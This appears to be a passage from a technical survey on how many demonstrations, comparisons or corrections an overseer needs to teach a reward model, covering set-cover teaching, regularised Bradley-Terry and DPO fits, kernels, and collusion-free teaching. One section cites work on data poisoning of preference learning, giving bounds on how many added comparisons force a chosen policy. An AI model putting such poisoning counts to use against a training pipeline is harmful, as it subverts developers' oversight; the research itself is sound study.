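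The greedy method can pick more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose the region has six faces, and demonstration A covers faces 1, 2 and 3, B covers 4, 5 and 6, and C covers 2, 3, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks C first because it covers the most faces, then needs A to cover face 1 and B to cover face 4. It uses three demonstrations, although A and B would have been enough.

Brown and Niekum based their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, on this idea. It first computes the best policy under the true reward. It then derives the inequalities that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class, the set of rewards under which that policy is best, and removes the redundant ones by linear programming. Next it generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state, finds which of the remaining inequalities each one implies, and greedily picks demonstrations until they cover all the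 inequalities.

Their small grid of white and grey cells shows how much the choice of demonstration matters. With a discount factor of 0.9, only two inequalities survive the redundancy test:

w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 2.539 × w_white.

The number 2.539 is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³, the discounted penalty for the detour through three white cells after subtracting the steps that both routes share. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner has to take the detour and conveys both inequalities. Another demonstration of the same policy from a different starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could still be equal.

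Brown and Niekum compared their algorithm with the earlier method that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining weights, using 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Their algorithm chose 17.2 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The volume method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs but left between 19% and 31% of actions wrong, so a low count may only mean that the teacher stopped too early. The volume method was also far slower, taking nearly three hours per grid in its most careful version, compared with about one second for Brown and Niekum's algorithm.

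*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, by Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), solves the same problem for a learner that copies actions directly instead of inferring a reward. The learner scores each action by a weighted sum of its features and keeps all the weights under which every demonstrated action is strictly best. Each alternative action gives a vector of feature differences, and together these vectors span a cone. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the policy if and only if it includes a vector along every extreme ray, or outer edge, of this cone. This is the earlier result about faces in another form, since each outer edge of the cone corresponds to one face of the region of weights.

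One of their examples is a game with six slots in a row, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the diamond with the most edges or, in a tie, the one furthest to the right. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards, but when the features are the slot number and the number of edges, the cone has only two extreme rays, so two demonstrations are enough. In one, the right choice is in slot 1 and the diamond in slot 6 has one edge fewer, which shows that one extra edge outweighs five places. The other has a tie and shows that further right is better. No single board can show both, because the first demonstration needs the right choice to be in slot 1, where there is no diamond to its left to tie with.

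When the cone has many extreme rays, finding the smallest set of demonstrations is hard. Bharti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof converts any set cover problem into a teaching problem. Each element to be covered becomes an arrow, and the arrows are arranged in a ring so that every one is an extreme ray. Each set of elements becomes a state whose demonstration produces exactly those arrows. A method that always found the fewest demonstrations would therefore solve every set cover problem. The construction needs at least three features, because with two features the cone has at most two extreme rays.

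So the difficulty comes from bundling several inequalities into one piece of feedback. Corrections that carry one inequality each avoid it, but only if the reward is a single weighted sum. Suppose instead that a rule accepts an outcome only if it passes two linear tests, such as being accurate enough for its length and polite enough for its bluntness. A rejection then shows that the outcome failed at least one test, but not which one. Servedio proves that for such rules, even finding the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard.

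The greedy method may be good enough in practice. Bharti and colleagues tried it on a constructed family of problems whose true minimum they could work out by hand, and it found the minimum every time. The guarantees are weaker. Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that constant, about 63%, is the usual guarantee for how much a greedy method covers with a fixed number of picks. The standard guarantee for the number of picks needed to cover everything grows logarithmically. Bharti and colleagues give it as log(k) times the minimum, where k is the number of alternative actions. This can't be quite right when k is 1, because it would be zero. The exact factor is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.1 for four alternatives.

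### Which kind of feedback narrows the reward fastest

A demonstration carries several inequalities and a comparison carries one, so they may differ in how well they use an overseer's time. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four types of noise-free feedback in a small grid with two reward weights. They define a comparison as between any two paths, and a correction as pairing the robot's own path with a better one from the same starting point. For each type, they drew feedback at random and measured the fraction of possible weights that remained consistent with it, averaged over 100 draws. The table ranks the types from 1, which left the fewest weights, to 4, which left the most.

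| Type | What one item says | Five random items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | This path beats the alternatives from the same start | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison | This path beats that one | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | The improved path beats the robot's | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stop | Halting here beats carrying on | 4 | 4 |

A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, and further demonstrations added little. Comparisons narrowed the weights much less at first but nearly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 items. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off early because their inequalities constrained the weights in similar directions.

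The order changes with unlimited data. Comparisons can show which of two bad paths is worse, which demonstrations never do. The other three types of feedback are all special cases of comparisons, so a full set of comparisons must narrow the possible weights at least as much as any of them. Larian and colleagues prove that it narrows them strictly more, assuming at least one comparison doesn't already follow from the other feedback.

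The small-budget results are limited evidence about teaching, because nobody chose the five items. With two weights, the region that remains after every possible comparison is a wedge with two sides, so a teacher who knew the target could match the unlimited-data result with just two comparisons. The experiment shows that demonstrations are the safer choice when an overseer gives feedback without planning it.

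### What one environment leaves open

All the counts so far apply to a fixed pool, and the environment limits what the pool can contain. Just as answers of equal length don't determine the weight on length, teaching a cleaning robot in a flat without stairs doesn't determine the weight on falling downstairs, which could even be large and positive.

Larian and colleagues prove this in general for two environments that have the same features. Suppose the second environment allows a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce. Then some direction in weight space is at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to all of those in the second. Adding any multiple of that direction to the true weights leaves every label in the first environment unchanged, so more feedback from that environment can't rule out the altered weights, even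 when the multiple is large enough to reverse a label in the second.

They also sampled 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid to see how much the ambiguity varies. Some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a large region. These regions come from optimal demonstrations alone, so a full set of comparisons might have narrowed them further.

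They address this by choosing environments as well as feedback. Their algorithm lists every inequality that any feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It greedily picks environments until together they can produce the whole list, then greedily picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 six-by-six grids and 50 layouts of a game in which the player must avoid lava. They held out ten layouts of each kind for the final test and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The baseline spread the same number of feedback items at random across the environments.

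In the grids, the algorithm achieved zero regret on the held-out layouts with every type of feedback, meaning the robot earned as much reward as the best possible policy. In the lava game, regret was close to zero. The random baseline did worse in every case, even though it used slightly more environments (with demonstrations in the lava game, an average of 7.1 compared with the algorithm's 5.5). Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback for the algorithm. They required 12 environments, and in a set of maps covering all 50 lava layouts they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none. When the feedback was random, however, emergency stops did better than comparisons in the lava game. People hit the stop button just before the lava, which reveals the most important weight, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch the lava.

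The number of items this algorithm selects is not a teaching dimension. As Larian and colleagues describe it, the algorithm removes duplicate inequalities but not redundant ones, so it may include labels that already follow from others. The proofs also assume a learner that keeps every consistent reward, whereas theirs picks a single one by looking for weights that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin. The zero regret on the held-out layouts therefore applies only to the reward it picked, and another reward consistent with the same feedback might have done worse there.

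## Counting corrections for a fitted reward model

Fitting a reward model produces a single reward function, even when many others agree with every label. An overseer who knows how the fitting procedure selects among them can sometimes teach the model with far fewer corrections. But corrections that are enough to teach a learner that keeps every consistent reward function may not be enough to teach a fitted model.

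The fit minimises a loss plus a penalty. Suppose the reward is linear, r = w · φ, and let z be the feature difference φ(better) − φ(worse) in a comparison. The learner returns the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−w·z)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum adds up the Bradley-Terry loss on each comparison. This loss is large when the weights score the worse outcome well above the better one. ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. For any λ above zero there is exactly one minimum, so even real-valued weights can have a finite teaching set.

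Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for several learners of this kind. One of them is logistic regression, which is the same calculation as fitting a Bradley-Terry model to feature differences. Teaching the exact weights w takes

n = λ‖w‖² / 0.2785, rounded up,

whatever the number of features. Teaching only the direction of w, meaning the ratios between the weights, takes one comparison.

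### Where the formula comes from

At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives the optimality condition

λw = Σ z / (1 + e^(w·z)).

The left side is the effect of the penalty on w, and the right side is the opposing effect of the comparisons. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(w·z)) is the probability the fitted model gives to the opposite label, so a label the model already expects has very little effect.

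Let t = w · z be the better outcome's lead in points of reward. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

λ‖w‖² = Σ t / (1 + e^t).

A near-tie contributes little to this sum because t is small, and a lopsided comparison contributes little because the model already predicts its label with high probability. A comparison with t = 1 contributes 0.269, and one with t = 3 contributes 0.142. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1 + e^(−t), so the contribution peaks at t ≈ 1.2785, where it equals t − 1, or about 0.2785. Since n comparisons can contribute at most 0.2785n, the overseer needs at least λ‖w‖²/0.2785 of them.

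This many comparisons are enough. Suppose all n comparisons are identical, with z = t·w/‖w‖² and t chosen so that t/(1 + e^t) = λ‖w‖²/n. Rounding n up guarantees that such a t exists. Both sides of the optimality condition then equal λw, and because there is only one minimum, the learner returns w.

The number of comparisons needed does not depend on the number of features because these comparisons push the weights only along w, and the penalty sets the weights to zero in every other direction. This requires the penalty to cover every weight. If it omits ten of a hundred weights, another of Liu and Zhu's lower bounds requires at least eleven comparisons. With no penalty, the contributions t/(1 + e^t) must sum to zero, so some labels have to contradict the target. The overseer then needs at least one more comparison than there are features.

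### Two worked cases

Suppose an assistant's reward depends on accuracy and brevity. The table applies the formula to two targets.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength λ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weights on accuracy and brevity | 1.6 and 1.2 | 4 and 3 |
| Length ‖w‖ | 2 | 5 |
| λ‖w‖² | 0.4 | 25 |
| Divided by 0.2785 | 1.44 | 89.8 |
| Comparisons needed | 2 | 90 |
| Lead t in each comparison | 0.545 | 1.2 |

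In the second case, the better answer in each comparison scores 0.192 higher on accuracy and 0.144 higher on brevity, so it leads by 4 × 0.192 + 3 × 0.144 = 1.2 points. The total push is 90 × 0.192/(1 + e^1.2) = 4 on the accuracy weight and 3 on the brevity weight. Together these match λw.

The 90 comparisons don't have to be identical. Half could have an extra difference at right angles to w and the other half the opposite difference, because the two would cancel. But all 90 labels must favour the same side to offset the penalty, even though the target weights predict that people would pick the worse answer about 21 times in 90.

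The same thing happens when a learner fits numerical scores by ridge regression (least squares with the same penalty). Liu and Zhu note that the teacher "intentionally overshoots the target". With the second set of weights, one example is enough if the overseer reports a score of 26 for an outcome that deserves 25. If she can only label an outcome "better", she can't exaggerate, so she has to repeat the label.

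The count also depends on the loss. A support vector machine, which penalises any lead below one point, needs λ‖w‖² examples, rounded up, which is 1 and 25 in the two cases. The slope of its loss stays constant until the lead reaches one point, so each example can contribute up to 1 instead of 0.2785.

One comparison is enough to teach the direction because the right side of the optimality condition is then a multiple of z, so the fitted weights must point along z. In the second case, the largest weights that one comparison can produce are about 0.42 and 0.32. These weights are in the right ratio and rank every pair of answers correctly, including pairs the overseer never considered. If the scale matters too, as it does when developers train with a fixed penalty β, the overseer needs all 90 comparisons. The one-comparison scheme fails the collusion-free condition, since any two targets less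 than a right angle apart are consistent with each other's comparison.

The formula also limits the length of the fitted weight vector to at most √(0.2785n/λ) for any data set, whether or not someone chose the data to be helpful. With λ = 1, a thousand comparisons give a length of at most 16.7.

### When the smallest consistent set fails

In the earlier pool of five comparisons, the smallest teaching set had four comparisons for an overseer who weighted accuracy, brevity and warmth at 1, 1 and 2. A learner that fits those four labels with λ = 1 gets weights of about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31. The fitted reward is then higher for an answer that gains a point of accuracy and loses a point of warmth, which the overseer had labelled as worse.

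The fit gets this label wrong because lengthening the weights to correct it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the loss. With λ = 0.1, the same four labels give about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.3, and the fit gets every comparison in the pool right. Repeating each label ten times while keeping λ at 1 has the same effect, because the fit depends only on the balance between the loss and the penalty. So an overseer who has found the sides of her region still needs to check how many copies of each correction the fit requires.

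### Adding corrections to existing data

An overseer rarely starts with an empty data set. The old comparisons already push on the weights, so the new ones only have to make up the shortfall. If t is again the lead that the target weights give to whichever outcome the label calls better, then

shortfall = λ‖w‖² − Σ t/(1 + e^t), summed over the old comparisons.

When the shortfall is positive, the number of new comparisons needed is the shortfall divided by 0.2785, rounded up. Otherwise, one new comparison is enough, or none if the old data already produce w.

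A bad old label can affect the count much more than a good one. A label that agrees with the target reduces the shortfall by at most 0.2785, so it saves about one new comparison at best. A label that contradicts the target has a negative t and can increase the shortfall without limit. An error of three points adds 2.86 to the shortfall, which takes about ten new comparisons to cancel. In the first worked case, a thousand old labels, each wrong by one point, would raise the count from 2 to 2,627.

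A large data set isn't necessarily an obstacle, though. If the old labels came from people who shared the target reward and erred as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the effects of correct and mistaken labels cancel on average, so the shortfall stays near λ‖w‖², apart from random variation that grows with the square root of the number of labels.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a system adopt a chosen policy. The mathematics is the same for an overseer repairing an inherited data set. Their construction points the new comparisons along w, which satisfies the optimality condition only if λw minus the push from the old data also points along w. Pointing the new comparisons along that difference instead fixes the problem and gives the same count.

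For tasks with a single decision and feature vectors no longer than 1, they prove that the number of added comparisons need not exceed

(λ‖w‖² + 2n̄‖w‖) / 0.2785, rounded up,

where n̄ is the number of old comparisons and w is a reward that produces the target policy. This is an upper bound, and it allows for the worst case, in which every old label contradicts the target by as much as the features permit. With ‖w‖ = 2, each old comparison adds up to 14.4 new ones, so a thousand could require about 14,400. Nika and colleagues point out that in the best case the old data already lead to the target policy and the overseer needs to add nothing.

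With no old data, the bound reduces to Liu and Zhu's formula. It is only an upper bound here, because the target is a policy, and a reward with smaller weights might produce a policy that is close enough. If the system takes the highest-scoring action, a whole region of rewards produces the target policy, much like Brown and Niekum's behavioural equivalence class. Nika and colleagues require the target policy to win by some margin, and their upper bound without old data is, before rounding, proportional to the square of that margin.

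### Direct preference optimisation

Nika and colleagues also analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a normalising constant. The loss has the same logistic form as before, but with β(θ − θ₀) · z in place of w · z, where θ₀ is the original model's parameter vector and θ is the new one. The penalty is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the parameters towards θ₀ rather than towards zero.

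The same derivation shows that teaching θ exactly takes λ‖θ − θ₀‖²/0.2785 comparisons, rounded up. The strength β does not affect this number because a teacher who can construct any feature difference can make it 1/β times as large. Nika and colleagues accept any policy within a tolerance of the target, which reduces the distance slightly. The table shows which of their bounds are upper and which are lower.

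| Learner | Old comparisons | Bound | Number to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | None | Upper | λ‖w‖²/0.2785 |
| Separate reward model | n̄ | Upper | Grows in proportion to n̄ |
| DPO | None | Upper and lower | About λ‖θ − θ₀‖²/0.2785 |
| DPO | n̄ | Upper | Grows in proportion to n̄ |
| DPO | n̄ | Lower | The count without old data, minus n̄ |

The upper and lower bounds for DPO without old data have the same formula but use different tolerances, so they establish how the count scales but not its exact value. With old data, the lower bound becomes useless once n̄ exceeds the count without old data. There is no lower bound for the separate reward model.

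Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target policy is from the original model, the more strongly DPO stays near the original compared with a separate reward model. This conclusion seems to depend heavily on how the penalties are set. If both methods use the same features, the reward that produces θ is w = β(θ − θ₀), so without old data the separate reward model needs β² times as many comparisons as DPO. With β = 0.1, a target that takes 90 comparisons with a reward model at λ = 1 takes 8,978 with DPO.

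But that calculation uses the same λ for both penalties, although one applies to reward weights and the other to policy parameters. Setting DPO's penalty to λβ² would make the two counts equal. The gap therefore comes from the choice of penalty and isn't evidence that DPO is inherently harder to correct.

### What the formulas assume

The teacher has to know the loss and the penalty. If an overseer prepares the 90 comparisons for λ = 1 and the developers use λ = 2, the weights point in the right direction but are about a third too short.

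The overseer must also be able to construct any feature difference. Nika and colleagues explain that for a language model, this means taking one response and finding another whose internal representation differs from the first's by roughly a given vector, which is a lot to ask of someone correcting drafts. Liu and Zhu don't study finite pools, but a counting argument shows that exact teaching from a finite pool fails for almost every target. The pool yields only countably many data sets, even with repeats, and each gives one set of weights, while the possible real-valued weights are uncountable. The overseer would have to settle for teaching approximate weights or only the ranking of the pool.

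Finally, the features must stay fixed while the weights change. This holds if developers freeze a network and fit only a linear layer on top of it. If the features themselves have to be taught, the count depends on their number again. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, studies a learner that must recover how features relate to one another from judgements that one combination is closer to a second than to a third. It keeps any answer consistent with the feedback. With p features whose relations have rank r, roughly the number of independent directions they span, the count is of the order of

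r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1.

For ten features of rank four, the expression equals 17. In an experiment of that size, several methods of choosing the feedback matched the original model's prediction error with 55 judgements. The construction relies on judgements of exact equality, which corrections don't provide, so these figures don't transfer directly to an overseer's task.

### Kernels and neural networks

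The nearest extension beyond linear rewards is to kernel learners, which use a measure of similarity between examples and so amount to linear models fitted to a much longer, sometimes infinite, list of features. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues studied such learners without a regularization penalty in *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020), and Qian, Liu and colleagues added one in *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners* (2022).

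| Kernel, with d inputs | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proportional to d | 1 |
| Polynomial of degree k | Proportional to C(d + k − 1, k) | At most C(d + k − 1, k), fewer for some targets |
| Gaussian, exact | Infinite | Infinite |
| Gaussian, within error ε | d raised to a power of order log²(1/ε) | Of order 1/ε² |

With ten inputs and degree three, C(d + k − 1, k) is 220. These 220 features all depend on the same ten inputs, so most combinations of feature values don't correspond to any real example. The teacher can therefore no longer construct every feature difference she might want, so the penalty doesn't bring the polynomial count down to one for every target.

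Some targets can't be taught exactly with a Gaussian kernel, because the fitted function is a sum of one bump per example and those targets need infinitely many. Qian and colleagues prove this for every loss and penalty. The result also holds for comparisons, which add two bumps each. Their finite counts are for squared error and the support vector machine's loss, so they don't give a number for the Bradley-Terry model.

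Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations*, study how small a neural network's training set can be if someone designs the examples. Their network has two layers and L hidden units, and it learns a numerical function that depends on only r combinations of its d inputs. They prove that a synthetic data set of about r²d + L stored numbers, up to constant and logarithmic factors, can reproduce a network that performs well on new data. With d = 1,000, r = 3 and L = 10,000, r²d + L is 19,000. Ordinary training in this setting needs on the order of d² examples, or a million, each containing a thousand numbers.

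This amount is enough for good performance, not the minimum needed to fix one function. It suggests that the structure of the target matters more than the number of inputs. Kinoshita and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 500 synthetic images trained a network to about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 54% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose estimated intrinsic dimension is roughly twice as high.

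*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies teaching theory to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The teacher repeatedly picks the training sequences on which the network's output is furthest from the target. This method cut fine-tuning time for language models by 13% without reducing accuracy, but it does not identify a smallest teaching set.

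None of these results covers a deep reward model fitted to comparisons, and there appears to be no published teaching dimension for one. The derivation for linear rewards no longer applies when developers train the whole network, because every comparison also changes the features and the loss can have many minima. The optimality condition may then hold at several different rewards, and the starting weights and the order of the data can affect which one the developers get.

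## The collusion-free condition and what it costs

An overseer who knows how the learner chooses among consistent rewards can give fewer corrections. For example, one comparison is enough to teach a fitted reward model the direction of its weights. Taken far enough, this cooperation is no longer teaching. If the overseer and the learner number all the candidate rewards and all the comparisons in advance, she can indicate the reward she wants by labelling the comparison that has the same number, and the learner can ignore the label.

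In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) call this a coding trick. They point out that a human teacher may be unable to agree on such a numbering with the machine, because the two represent the target differently. Counts that allow codes are therefore a poor guide to what an overseer can achieve by judging outcomes. The most widely used safeguard, from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993), lets the teacher adapt to a particular learner but excludes codes like this one.

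### What the condition requires

A teacher and a learner meet the Goldman-Mathias condition if two things hold for every target r in the reward class:

- The teacher gives a set of labels T(r), all of them true of r.
- The learner returns r when it receives T(r), and also when it receives T(r) plus any further labels that are true of r.

Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, call a learner persistent if it keeps its conclusion when it receives more true labels. Zilles and colleagues picture an adversary between teacher and learner who can add true labels but can't remove or change any. Since the adversary can supply any label the teacher left out, the teacher can't send a message by omitting one.

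The numbering trick fails this test. In the earlier shopping example, asking the owner first is better at or above some threshold price. Suppose the owner and learner agree that labelling the price p means the threshold is 12 − p. The owner then teaches a threshold of 9 by labelling the price 3, and a threshold of 8 by labelling the price 4. Buying is better at both prices under either threshold, so a learner that receives both labels can't tell which threshold the owner meant.

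One label can be enough even without a code. Suppose the learner always picks the highest threshold that fits its labels. To teach a threshold of 9, the owner labels asking as better at 9, which rules out 10 and 11, so the learner returns 9. Further true labels may rule out lower thresholds but never 9. With this learner, every threshold takes one label, although the teaching dimension is 2.

The condition requires only that the learner keep its conclusion when it receives more labels consistent with that conclusion. It doesn't matter whether anyone intended a code or agreed on one beforehand, and a scheme from Zilles and colleagues violates the condition without any such agreement. With three prices and thresholds from 1 to 4, the smallest teaching set for a threshold of 2 is "buy at 1, ask at 2", and for a threshold of 3 it is "buy at 2, ask at 3". "Buy at 1" appears only in the smallest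 set for 2, so a learner that expects helpful examples can conclude 2 from that label alone. By the same reasoning, it can conclude 3 from "ask at 3" alone. But both labels are true of both thresholds, so a learner that receives both can't keep both conclusions.

Zilles and colleagues propose a different test, which their scheme passes. If someone renumbers the candidates and the examples, or swaps the two labels on an example, the teaching sets must change in the same way. The test excludes any scheme that relies on an arbitrary numbering, but it doesn't guarantee persistence.

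Both tests treat the corrections as a set that arrives all at once. Overseers usually give corrections one at a time, and the learner may change its hypothesis between them. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) extends the Goldman-Mathias condition to that setting, but describes collusion-free teaching there as "not well understood".

### Why persistence means no clashes

Two targets clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching examples. Fallat and colleagues prove that a scheme meets the Goldman-Mathias condition if and only if no two of its targets clash. They credit the argument to Colin de la Higuera's 1997 paper on learning grammars.

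Suppose first that r and r′ clash, and that the learner is given T(r) and T(r′) together. All the labels are true of r, so a persistent learner that returns r for T(r) must still return r. They are also all true of r′, so it must return r′ as well, but it cannot return both.

If no two targets clash, a learner can look for a target r that is consistent with all the labels it has received, where those labels include all of T(r). At most one target can qualify, because two qualifying targets would each be consistent with the other's teaching set, which is a clash. If the learner has received T(r) and any number of other labels true of r, then r qualifies, so the learner returns it.

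The smallest number of labels that avoids clashes is therefore the smallest number any collusion-free scheme can achieve. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) introduced this number as the no-clash teaching dimension. Like the ordinary teaching dimension, it is the size of the largest teaching set the best scheme uses.

### Four rewards with one label each

Suppose an overseer wants to settle two unrelated questions about an assistant's emails: whether short replies are better than long ones, and whether formal replies are better than casual ones. There are four possible targets, one for each pair of answers. A learner that keeps every reward consistent with the labels needs both labels, but a no-clash scheme needs only one.

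| Target | Short is | Formal is | Label the overseer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Worse | Worse | Short is worse |
| Short only | Better | Worse | Formal is worse |
| Formal only | Worse | Better | Formal is better |
| Both | Better | Better | Short is better |

Each label is true of two targets. For instance, "short is worse" is true of "neither" and "formal only". These two targets don't clash, because the label for "formal only" is false of "neither". The other pairs work the same way.

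This scheme meets the Goldman-Mathias condition, but it is hard to call it teaching. The learner concludes from "short is worse" that formal is worse too, even though that label is only about length. The scheme also fails Zilles and colleagues' test, because swapping the two questions leaves the target "neither" unchanged but changes its label from "short is worse" to "formal is worse".

The scheme works only if the learner starts with no hypothesis before the first label, as Fallat and colleagues observe. If a persistent learner starts with "neither", it must keep that hypothesis until a label contradicts it. The overseer then has to teach "short only" with "short is better" and "formal only" with "formal is better", which leaves no single label for "both". A reward model gives scores before anyone corrects it, so an overseer shouldn't count on the scheme to save labels.

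With m unrelated questions, Fallat and colleagues prove that the no-clash teaching dimension is m/2, rounded up. The overseer can achieve this by pairing off the questions and using the table for each pair. To see that she can't do better, call two targets neighbours if they differ on exactly one comparison. At least one of them must have that comparison in its teaching set, or they would clash. Adding up the sizes of all the teaching sets therefore gives at least the number of neighbouring pairs. This proves a lower bound for any class:

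no-clash teaching dimension ≥ ½ × (average number of neighbours), rounded up.

Here every target has m neighbours, one for each question, so the bound is m/2.

With ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible targets. A learner that keeps every consistent reward needs ten labels, and the best collusion-free scheme needs five. An unrestricted code needs only three, because there are 1,161 different sets of up to three labels and each target can be given its own set of true labels. Two labels are too few, since they allow only 201 sets. In this case, ruling out codes therefore requires two more labels, but the total is still half the teaching dimension.

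### Recursive and preference-based teaching

Two older collusion-free methods rely on less arbitrary conventions. Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, starts with the candidates that have the smallest teaching sets. The teacher sets these aside, finds the smallest teaching sets for the rest as if the first group didn't exist, and repeats until none remain. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest set the teacher needs in any round.

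This fixes the example in which a default action is wrong in at most one of 10,000 situations. One label is enough to teach any exception. Once the teacher has set those candidates aside, only "no exception" remains, and it needs no labels. The number of labels needed falls from 10,000 to 1. But the learner must assume that the default is fine in every situation until a correction shows otherwise, so it will mistake an overseer who hasn't looked for one who approves.

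*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) makes such assumptions explicit. The teacher and the learner know the same order of preference among the candidates, and the learner returns the most preferred candidate that is consistent with the labels. The teacher's labels therefore only have to rule out the candidates that the learner prefers to the target. Adding true labels can rule out more candidates but never the target, so the learner is persistent. The learner that takes the highest consistent threshold is an example.

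For a finite class, the number of labels needed under the best preference order is exactly the recursive teaching dimension. For infinite classes, the two numbers can differ greatly. If prices and thresholds can be any real number, the recursive teaching dimension is infinite, but a learner that prefers higher thresholds can still learn any threshold from one label, in which the owner marks asking as better at exactly the threshold price.

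Gao and colleagues also prove that six labels can teach any half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, in any number of dimensions. A linear reward divides feature differences in this way, so six comparisons would seem to be enough to teach the exact ratios between any number of weights. But the result must depend on examples that lie exactly on the boundary, which for a reward means comparisons between tied outcomes.

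An overseer who only ever marks one outcome as strictly better, and never marks a tie, can't teach exact weights through any collusion-free scheme with a finite number of labels, even if the target is just the ratio between two weights. Any finite set of these labels leaves an interval around the true ratio. There are uncountably many targets, so for some fixed width, uncountably many of them have intervals that extend at least that far on both sides. Two of those targets must be closer together than that width, so they clash, meaning each is consistent with the other's labels.

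### The same labels under two conventions

Fallat and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the Goldman-Mathias condition with pairs of no-clash teachers. The teachers in each pair use the same examples but assign them to different targets. For instance, three drafts, A, B and C, have six possible rankings, and each ranking takes one label under either of the conventions below.

| Ranking, best first | Label under convention 1 | Label under convention 2 |
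|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B beats C | A beats B |
| A, C, B | A beats C | C beats B |
| C, A, B | A beats B | C beats A |
| C, B, A | C beats B | B beats A |
| B, C, A | C beats A | B beats C |
| B, A, C | B beats A | A beats C |

Neither convention has any clashes, and each uses all six possible labels once. If an overseer follows convention 1 and wants the ranking A, B, C, she says that B beats C. A learner that follows convention 2 concludes that she wants B, C, A, which puts her favourite draft last. To avoid this, the learner has to know which convention she is using, and Fallat and colleagues argue that telling it could itself count as collusion.

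They therefore define a stricter condition, strong collusion-avoidance. For a finite class, it requires that only one way of matching the teacher's label sets to the targets makes every set consistent with its target. A learner that knows which sets the teacher uses can then work out which target each set stands for.

Preference-based teaching passes this test on finite classes. The labels for the least preferred target must rule out every other candidate, so that set can teach only that target. Once that target is removed, the same argument applies to the next least preferred, and so on up the order. Fallat and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a strongly collusion-avoiding scheme needs at most k labels, then some preference order also needs at most k.

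The stricter condition can require many more corrections. For ten unrelated questions, it raises the number from five back to ten, so the overseer saves nothing compared with teaching a learner that keeps every consistent reward. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) constructs classes with a much wider gap. In the construction, every pair of n candidates plays one match, and the pool has n comparisons, one for each candidate. Candidate j assigns the label "better" to its own comparison and to those of all the candidates it defeated. To teach candidate j, the overseer gives only the "better" label on j's own comparison. Candidates i and j would clash only if each had defeated the other, which is impossible in a single match, so one label is always enough.

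But if the match results are random, the recursive teaching dimension is almost always close to log₂ n. With about a million candidates, Simon's formula guarantees that some tournament has a recursive teaching dimension of at least 7, while its no-clash teaching dimension stays at 1. No finite class could have a much larger gap, because the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds log₂ n.

The stricter condition seems the better standard for an overseer, because a preference order is a claim about the learner that she could try to test, such as "it assumes the default is fine". The conventions for three drafts are arbitrary tables that an ordinary learner would have no reason to follow. Strong collusion-avoidance still assumes that the learner follows the order she has in mind.

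### Why the fitted model's single comparison fails

A single comparison can teach the direction of a fitted reward, but this fails the collusion-free condition because any two targets less than 90 degrees apart clash. Adding one more true label can then make the learned direction wrong.

Suppose the true weights on accuracy and brevity are 4 and 3. The overseer prefers an answer that is 0.8 points more accurate and 0.6 points briefer than another, and the weights fitted to this label have the correct ratio of 4 to 3. A second correct label is then added, for an answer that is one point more accurate and equally brief. The two feature differences have the same length, so the direction of the fitted weights is now halfway between them and the ratio becomes 3 to 1. The second label makes the reward model worse even though the overseer agrees with it, because the model now scores an answer higher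 if it gains one point of accuracy and loses two points of brevity, a trade she would refuse.

The larger counts for teaching exact weights fail for the same reason. The 90 comparisons in the earlier example balance the penalty exactly, so any further true comparison shifts the weights. Even repeating an existing label shifts them, although the theory treats examples as a set, in which repeats make no difference.

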